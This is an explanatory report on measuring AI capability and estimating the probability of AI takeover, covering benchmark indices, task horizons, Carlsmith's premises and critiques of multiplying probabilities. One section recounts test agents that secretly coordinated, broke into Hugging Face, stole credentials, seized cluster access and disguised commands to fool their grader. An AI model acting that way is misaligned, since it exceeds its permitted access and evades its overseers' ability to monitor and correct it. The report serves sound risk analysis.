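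Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success, added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. A damage curve based on loss would have rated GPT-4.5 the most dangerous of the four models, although o3 was more capable.

Developers could also manipulate the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is highly capable but never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives probability zero to any text containing a Z, and −ln 0 is infinite. An auditor would catch that trick, but Larsen and his coauthors expect subtler ones.

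### A merged benchmark score

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 percent on it. The expected score rises to 73 percent when α(C − D) is 1 and to 88 percent when it is 2. Epoch AI fits the values to all the known results together, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

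In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. In September it had estimated the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before. It dated the change to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

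Epoch AI's scores are imprecise. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to about half a year of progress at the recent pace. Scores also change after publication. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166 in October. The method estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can shift the others.

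The index might not track danger, because models with equal totals can have different abilities. Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone worried about cyberattacks would therefore rank the two models differently than the total alone would suggest. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

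### Task length

The evaluation nonprofit METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks, most of them in software, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". Hours are easier to interpret than index points, which helps explain why the measure became popular.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025.

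METR needed harder tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the old tasks were that long, and for many of the long ones METR had only guessed how long a person would need. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, when Anthropic released the model, it would have reached 68 hours by November. The lower figure of 27 hours may reflect the new tasks and the uncertainty of the old estimate more than any slowdown, but it shows how much the measured horizon depends on the test.

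METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people citing a chart about software tasks as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

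The 50 percent threshold has no fixed relation to harm either, so the same time horizon can be enough for one kind of catastrophe but not for another. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, and 500 independent attempts with a 1 percent chance each give a 99.3 percent chance of at least one. An AI system trying to deceive its developers for months might have to avoid making even one mistake, and a 50 percent success rate would be far too low for that.

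### Milestones and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The next is a superhuman AI researcher that could replace the company's research staff as well. The last is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

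The AI Futures Model dates its first milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a level that its builders consider sufficient for automated coding. It then adds a feedback loop in which AI coders speed up experiments and AI systems with better research judgment choose more useful ones. The resulting algorithms raise effective compute, which produces more capable AI. Computing power for experiments limits how fast the loop can run. In GATE, by contrast, AI speeds up AI research only by making society richer and so able to invest more. The AI Futures Model produces dates for its milestones but, like GATE, contains no probability of catastrophe.

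METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides evidence for the feedback. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strongly it supports the estimate.

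Milestones describe abilities that plausibly matter for takeover. An AI that can do all of a company's research could help build its own successors with little human involvement. But people can argue for months about whether a system has passed a milestone, and a series of yes-or-no events doesn't measure progress between them. The order of the milestones may also not match the order in which some dangers arise. AI could help someone make a biological weapon before it can replace a software team, and a company that closely supervised an automated coder might see no catastrophe.

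### Why none of them behaves like temperature

Warming a given body of water by one degree Celsius takes almost the same amount of heat whether the water starts at 10 degrees or 20. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index appears to have equal steps because of the S-shaped formula its designers chose. They could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the formula to match, and predict every benchmark result exactly as well as before. Choosing two reference models doesn't solve this, since it fixes only the scale's starting point and the size of its units.

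Unequal steps would matter little if a damage function were used only within the range of its data. If researchers had seen how often serious incidents occur at scores of 150, 160 and 170, they could record the rates and ignore the spacing. The spacing matters once they extend the curve to levels that no model has reached. Suppose the hazard doubles with every 10 index points. Plotted against the index, it curves steeply upward, but on a scale that also doubles with every 10 points, it is a straight line. A modeler who extends a straight line from recent data would therefore predict much more danger on the second scale than on the first. Climate economists disagree about whether losses rise with the square or the cube of warming, but they all measure warming in degrees.

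Temperature is also an imperfect guide to harm, since a heatwave kills fewer people in a city with air conditioning. AI's equivalents of air conditioning are safeguards and limits on access, and these can change overnight with no change in capability. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with safeguards against misuse and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted groups. The two share one underlying model, so they would get the same score on a measure of raw capability, but the danger depends on who can use each version and whether the safeguards work.

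Access also widens with time. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer can't recall it. A dangerous ability might therefore do little harm when one company first develops it and much more half a year later, even if the highest score on the index has not changed. Companies also use their strongest models internally before the public can test them. According to Faisal, Anthropic has deployed the most advanced system on its loss curve only internally, so a damage function based on public scores could miss the system most relevant to a takeover.

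## Takeover risk as a product of premises

The best-known estimate of takeover risk comes from Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he broke the path to disaster into six premises, guessed a probability for each and multiplied them together to get about 5 percent by 2070. His estimate uses neither a measure of capability nor a damage curve.

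### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best people at some kind of work that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue an objective. Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would happen if it acquired more computing power, or if people tried to switch it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models nothing beyond the board.

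Carlsmith uses "power" for whatever helps many different agents reach many different goals, such as money, computing power or influence. A system with almost any objective would therefore have some reason to seek it. The danger comes from misaligned systems, whose objectives differ from what their developers intended. A capable system trying to keep its power would actively resist efforts to correct the problem, unlike nuclear contamination, which is only hard to clean up.

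| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
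| 5. The problem grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional. The 40 percent for premise 5, for example, is the chance of permanent disempowerment if AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas.

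For premise 1, Carlsmith relied on forecasts by colleagues and surveys of experts. His main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialized tools might handle most tasks that seem to require a planning system.

He found premise 3 harder to judge. Developers choose systems that score well on tests, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives that produce the scores. But training that penalizes visible power-seeking might remove much of it, and companies have commercial and legal reasons not to release a system they distrust.

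Premise 4 depends partly on warning shots, Carlsmith's term for smaller failures that alert people to the danger. He expected a good number of them, but he doubted that every company and government would respond with enough care. He thought a world already suffering such damage would be in serious trouble, though it might still recover.

Carlsmith treats the total as a rough estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises.

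In May 2022 he raised the total to above 10 percent. The notes announcing the change give no reasons and no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. He could have reached the new total by raising premise 5 from 40 to 80 percent, which would reflect less faith in society's ability to recover from a disaster. He could also have reached it by raising premise 1 to 90 percent and premise 3 to 60 percent, which would reflect expecting faster progress and a harder technical problem.

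### Other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, commented on the report and gave their own estimates. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002 percent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (the AI safety researcher Nate Soares). The median was just under 3 percent, close to Carlsmith's original figure, but it represents the group poorly because two reviewers were above 60 percent and four were at or below 0.5 percent.

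Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then put the same premises to superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting contests. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the work, which also covered questions about when human-level AI would arrive. The forecasters answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

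| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Range among ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 10–90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20–90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1–80% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10–95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5–95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50–98% |

The last column leaves out Soares, who merged several premises, and an anonymous reviewer whose answers were incomplete or ambiguous.

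The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster on their medians and 14 percent on his numbers. The large disagreement is about whether people would regain control after such a disaster. The superforecasters expected that they would, while Carlsmith thought the loss of control might well become permanent. Their medians imply a 0.5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment, about a tenth of his 5.4 percent.

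Premise 6 adds another factor of more than two, but it is partly a question of values. Someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future after displacing people will give the premise a low probability, and no forecasting record shows whether they are right. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95 percent, their product would have risen only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. The product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual totals, and splitting a question into steps may bias the answer. They also gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth, would arrive by 2070, and a 6 percent chance that, if it did, AGI outside human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

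Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the forecasters' lower numbers. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust good short-term forecasters on a question about 2070. But he conceded that their numbers, together with the caution of markets and academic economists about explosive growth, had made him more skeptical of his own view.

The reviewers' extreme ranges for premises 3 and 5 are due to Thorstad's answers. Without him, the widest ranges are about ninefold, on premises 1 and 4, and each depends on a single low answer. Differences on several premises can still multiply into a large gap between totals, even when none of them is enormous. The researcher Ben Garfinkel's total was 0.4 percent and the forecaster Eli Lifland's was 30 percent, 75 times as high. Lifland's number for premise 3 was five times Garfinkel's, but they differed by a factor of no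 more than 2.7 on every other premise.

### A tree with four probabilities

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities instead of six. The authors, both economists, revised the paper in April 2026. They define doom as human extinction or permanent disempowerment and ask:

- p₁: How likely is transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, to arrive within a chosen period?
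- p₂: If it arrives, how likely is it to take over the most important decisions, with no way for people to interfere?
- p₃: If it takes over, how likely are its goals to conflict with human flourishing?
- p₄: If its goals are good at first, how likely is it to go wrong later and resist correction?

The second question covers voluntary handovers of power to AI as well as seizures against human wishes. Growiec and Prettner expect companies to hand over decisions voluntarily, because competitors that let AI decide would be faster and cheaper.

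There are two routes to doom. The AI may be misaligned when it takes over, or it may start out well and fail later, for example because its actions have side effects that nobody foresaw. The formula adds the two:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the routes separate, since an AI can fail later only if it wasn't misaligned from the start. Setting all four probabilities to 0.5 gives this result:

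| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 0.5 | 50% |
| Transformative AI, no takeover | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI: doom | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Takeover by aligned AI that fails later: doom | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Takeover by AI that stays aligned | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 6.25% |

If each answer in the tree has a 50 percent probability, the probability of doom is 12.5 + 6.25 = 18.75 percent. Growiec and Prettner call this case "radically agnostic". Nobody has evidence for the 50 percent figures, and applying them to a tree with different branches would give a different total.

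The second route matters most to people who are optimistic about the first. Raising p₄ from 0 to 1 increases the chance that a takeover ends in doom from 90 to 100 percent if p₃ is 0.9, but from 10 to 100 percent if p₃ is 0.1. Carlsmith's premises have no separate step for an AI that starts out aligned and goes wrong years later. But his fifth premise allows for people containing systems that have already done great damage, while Growiec and Prettner assume that a takeover is irreversible.

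Growiec and Prettner write that, to their knowledge, nobody has elicited expert estimates of the four probabilities. Their table lists nine sets of values, which they chose to roughly match overall estimates by well-known people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk. They call the values illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to those people.

The warning matters because many combinations produce the same total. A second set in the table assumes transformative AI is certain to arrive but gives only a 30 percent chance of takeover. With p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5, the total is 20 percent, almost the same as in the agnostic case. Yet someone who held the second view would consider a ban on handing critical decisions to AI much more achievable.

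The row for superforecasters shows that a total doesn't reveal which premises forecasters doubt. To match an estimate of 0.38 percent, Growiec and Prettner set the chance that transformative AI arrives at 20 percent and the other three probabilities at 10 percent each. The superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's premises put the arrival of APS systems at 80 percent, and most of their doubt was about the later steps. The two estimates come from separate exercises with different definitions, so they don't contradict each other.

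Growiec and Prettner use the tree to set up the question of how much risk a social planner should accept in exchange for faster growth, and they don't claim to know the true probability of doom.

### Thorstad's objection

Premises 3 and 4 draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, including power. Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest total, has since developed his doubts about this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which argues that the usual defenses establish a much weaker claim than Carlsmith's argument needs.

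Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power is useful to it, let alone enough power to disempower humanity.

Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can enter a permanent "off" state or a room with three states, where it can stay forever in the one with the highest reward. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, "off" gets the highest in a quarter of the arrangements, and a patient agent would avoid shutdown in the other three quarters. The theorems generalize this count, showing that for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the agent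 does at least as well by keeping more options open.

Thorstad makes three objections. The first is that the theorems concern shutdown and options, while the premise concerns power over people. Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense.

Second, the result depends on how the modeler defines the states. If the single "off" state is replaced with nine connected, harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the best of the twelve states is among those nine in three quarters of the arrangements. The same counting then predicts that most agents will choose to count sheep forever. Either this prediction is right and adding such states is an easy way to remove the danger, or it is absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between the nine states and being off, in which case counting states is not a good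 guide to what agents do.

Thorstad's last objection is that developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling the values of outcomes. A person could help an old woman cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those four acts favor a crime, but most people don't become criminals, because upbringing and moral learning shape their values. Training might shape an AI's values in the same way.

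These objections show that the theorems do not prove premise 4. They are weaker against Carlsmith, who tried to avoid relying on models of agents that maximize a mathematical function and argued informally from the usefulness of power. A failed proof also does not justify a probability near zero. Thorstad's 0.1 percent for premise 3 requires positive evidence that alignment will be easy.

Some of his evidence comes from asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave good moral reasons. The test shows that the model can recognize an atrocity when someone describes one, but a model's answer to a question may differ from its behavior during a long task.

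*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves, without the assumptions about rewards that Turner's team made, that an agent with randomly generated goals tends to prefer more power in several such senses.

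He also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25 percent chance, with the rest equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine prefers the first option. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. Nobody can say which option an agent will regard as more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

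The ambiguity shrinks when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent with that much power can get almost anything it might want. Whether it gains by attempting a takeover still depends on what it would get by cooperating. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the agent, a failed attempt 0 and peaceful cooperation 0.6. The agent gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds 60 percent, or 95 percent if cooperation is worth 0.95.

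This is a reason to expect the hazard to rise with capability, since a more capable system is more likely to succeed. It also suggests that developers can reduce the danger by making takeover difficult and cooperation attractive. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard alignment will be. He also notes that one agent's gain in power need not be another's loss, although it often will be when their goals conflict. His result therefore supports part of premise 4 but does not settle premise 3.

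### What recent agents show about the premises

When Carlsmith wrote his report, he thought existing AI systems either did no real planning or had no strategic awareness. By 2026 companies were selling agents that could do software tasks lasting many hours. Premise 1 requires more capable systems, ones that can almost fully automate work that brings power, but the probability of having them by 2070 now looks much higher than 65 percent. The commercial rush to build agents has also removed most of the doubt about premise 2.

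If both premises were certain and the later probabilities stayed the same, Carlsmith's 2021 total would rise from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. The superforecasters' product would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, so the main disagreement would remain.

The effect on individual reviewers varies more. The philosopher David Wallace and one of the anonymous reviewers each gave a total of 2 percent. Wallace's total would rise to 21 percent because he had put premise 1 at only 10 percent, while the anonymous reviewer's would rise to 5 percent. Wallace left premise 6 blank, and his totals here treat it as certain.

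Evidence on the later premises is scarcer, and the most striking comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The company had reduced safeguards for the test and meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of 898 tasks. Agents stuck on hard tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a system for storing software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and took passwords and other credentials. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

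METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected OpenAI's automated grader to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

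The incident partly supports the idea behind premise 4, because the agents engaged in small-scale power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, but access to other computers became useful for achieving a narrow goal. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials for the group. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others.

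It also weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized and joined it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes another agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

The agents were trying to pass a hacking test. They had been told to break into software, and they went far beyond the permitted target. The evidence doesn't show that they wanted lasting control over people, and the harm was far less than $1 trillion. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore preliminary.

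The more surprising the incident would be if premise 4 were false, the more it should raise the probability of that premise. Suppose such an event is twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Carlsmith's 65 percent would then rise to 79 percent and the superforecasters' 25 percent to 40 percent. The factor of two is only an illustration, and someone who regards the incident as ordinary cheating on a test would choose a factor close to one.

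The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while premise 4 refers to deployed systems. Carlsmith had noted that a disaster could begin with a system nobody intended to deploy, and this was one reason he regarded the product of his premises as a lower bound.

Premise 5, on which he and the superforecasters differ most, depends on whether people notice such failures and correct them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how important this was. They rebuilt the storage system, and agents were exchanging messages through it again by July 8. An alarm led to an investigation on July 19, after which OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model and delayed other training.

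People regained control, as the superforecasters would have expected, but only after agents had spent days inside two companies' systems. These agents were also easier to catch than the ones in premise 5 might be. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents disguised some of their commands, apparently to fool the grader. Society would find it harder to recover from a system that put the same effort into deceiving its human overseers.

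## How the way a risk is split changes the total

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe at about 5 percent. Someone who splits the same risk into three steps, or who lists ways to survive instead of steps toward disaster, can reach a very different total without knowing anything more about AI. Several critics think his method pushed his estimate too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

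The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50 percent chance, which made the total about 2 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers then gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

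The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), used this forecast as an example of a general error. People often give each stage the probability it seems to have today, rather than the probability it would have if all the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid numbers close to 0 or 100 percent, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky pointed out that the market price implied something like 90 percent for one of Trump's last two stages and 80 percent for the other, and that anyone who wrote down such numbers would have sounded overconfident.

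*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021) makes the same charge against Carlsmith. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that the format had produced it. But Carlsmith had also published a three-step version that came to about 5 percent. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one.

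Soares's own total fell from 77 percent in the three-step version, where his probabilities were 85, 95 and 95 percent, to 69 percent in the six-step version, which he filled in off the cuff. He took the gap as a sign that even he had not fully corrected for the problem.

Others defended breaking questions into stages. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters did this all the time. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities of independent events at all. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, all ten will succeed only 35 percent of the time, which is lower than many people would guess.

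### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The rule for combining steps is exact:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "if". The rule works for any number of steps, so correct conditional probabilities always multiply to the correct total. People make mistakes when they estimate the later terms.

Suppose a forecaster considers it equally likely that the world is "hard" or "easy", and that each of three premises leading to catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 in a hard world and 0.1 in an easy one. The chance that all three come true is 72.9 percent in a hard world and 0.1 percent in an easy one, which averages to 36.5 percent. If the forecaster instead averages each premise over the two worlds first, getting 0.5, and then multiplies the three averages, the total is 12.5 percent.

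The forecaster can recover the true figure by revising the chance of a hard world after each premise.

| Premise | Chance that the world is hard, if the earlier premises came true | Chance of this premise | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 36.5% |

The first premise is nine times as likely to come true in a hard world as in an easy one, so if it does, the world is probably hard. The chance of the second premise is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A forecaster who leaves it at 50 percent has ignored the evidence from the first premise. The relative error grows with the number of premises. With six, multiplying the average probabilities gives 1.6 percent, while the correct figure is 26.6 percent.

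Knowing the rule may not be enough to avoid the mistake. Yudkowsky suspects that people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

Dependence between premises can also push the total down. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the first premise has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and in the other these are reversed. Each premise averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 25 percent, but the true figure is 9 percent. Something like this could apply to Carlsmith's last steps if the worlds where a trillion-dollar AI disaster is most likely were also the ones where people would react most strongly to it.

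In replies that appear alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith accepted that a shared cause matters and proposed making it a premise of its own. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should estimate that skill directly. The shared causes Carlsmith suggested for AI included a sudden jump in capabilities and general institutional incompetence. He doubted that the technical difficulty of alignment had much to do with when AI would arrive or how well society would respond. If he is right, his premises are less closely linked than the three in the example.

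Carlsmith did see another kind of link between the premises, because he would trust pessimists such as Yudkowsky more on the rest if they turned out to be right about one. The calculation should include this link even if the premises have no common cause, because the probabilities describe what a forecaster knows.

### Counting ways to survive

A forecaster also chooses which outcome to split into a chain of requirements. Soares offered a version in which humanity reaches 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might answer 50, 75 and 60 percent, which gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, though Soares did not endorse those numbers. Carlsmith objected to this pessimistic chain for the same reason Yudkowsky objected to optimistic ones, which is that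 it overlooks other routes to the outcome. He argued that people might survive without all three conditions, since even a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

Eli Lifland, who estimated the risk at 30 percent using Carlsmith's six premises, had a related worry that the premises lead readers to ask whether one particular system will disempower humanity. Lasting safety requires that none of the many companies and governments able to build such a system deploys a dangerous one. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 percent. Lifland proposed estimating the chance of reaching a stable, safe state instead. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important, but he thought that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many unrelated risks.

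The table shows what happens when a forecaster answers 50 percent to every question in several different structures.

| Structure | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Doom requires six premises | 1.6% |
| Doom requires four routes to survival to fail | 6.25% |
| Doom requires three premises | 12.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner's tree | 18.75% |
| Survival requires three conditions | 87.5% |

The second row uses the structure that the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) propose in *AI Survival Stories*. The paper describes four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that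 would (oversight). Doom happens only if all four fail.

Doom here means extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. The totals therefore cannot be compared with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the method with five imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
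|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four routes has a 90 percent chance of failing, which makes the chance of doom 0.9⁴, or 65.6 percent. The paper describes the optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of doom to the optimist's. Their chances of survival, 34 and 99.99 percent, differ by a factor of about three. For a forecaster who gives each route a 5 to 25 percent chance of success, the paper puts the chance of doom between 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent.

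Cappelen and colleagues use these numbers to argue that the risk is at least 5 percent. A person who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent still has to be 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to bring the probability of doom down to 5 percent. They consider that much confidence hard to justify, because each route faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, would require every country to give up a technology it wants for itself.

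They account for dependence between the routes by defining each probability on the assumption that the earlier routes have failed. They also argue that the routes face structurally independent obstacles, but concede that alignment and oversight overlap, because AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. They assign the numbers in the table without calculating how much the failure of one route should lower confidence in the next.

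Suppose again that there are two equally likely worlds, and that each route fails with a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Multiplying the averages gives the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent, but the true figure is 32.8 percent. A shared cause therefore also raises the risk when a model lists ways to survive, because every route has to fail, which is still a chain of "and" steps.

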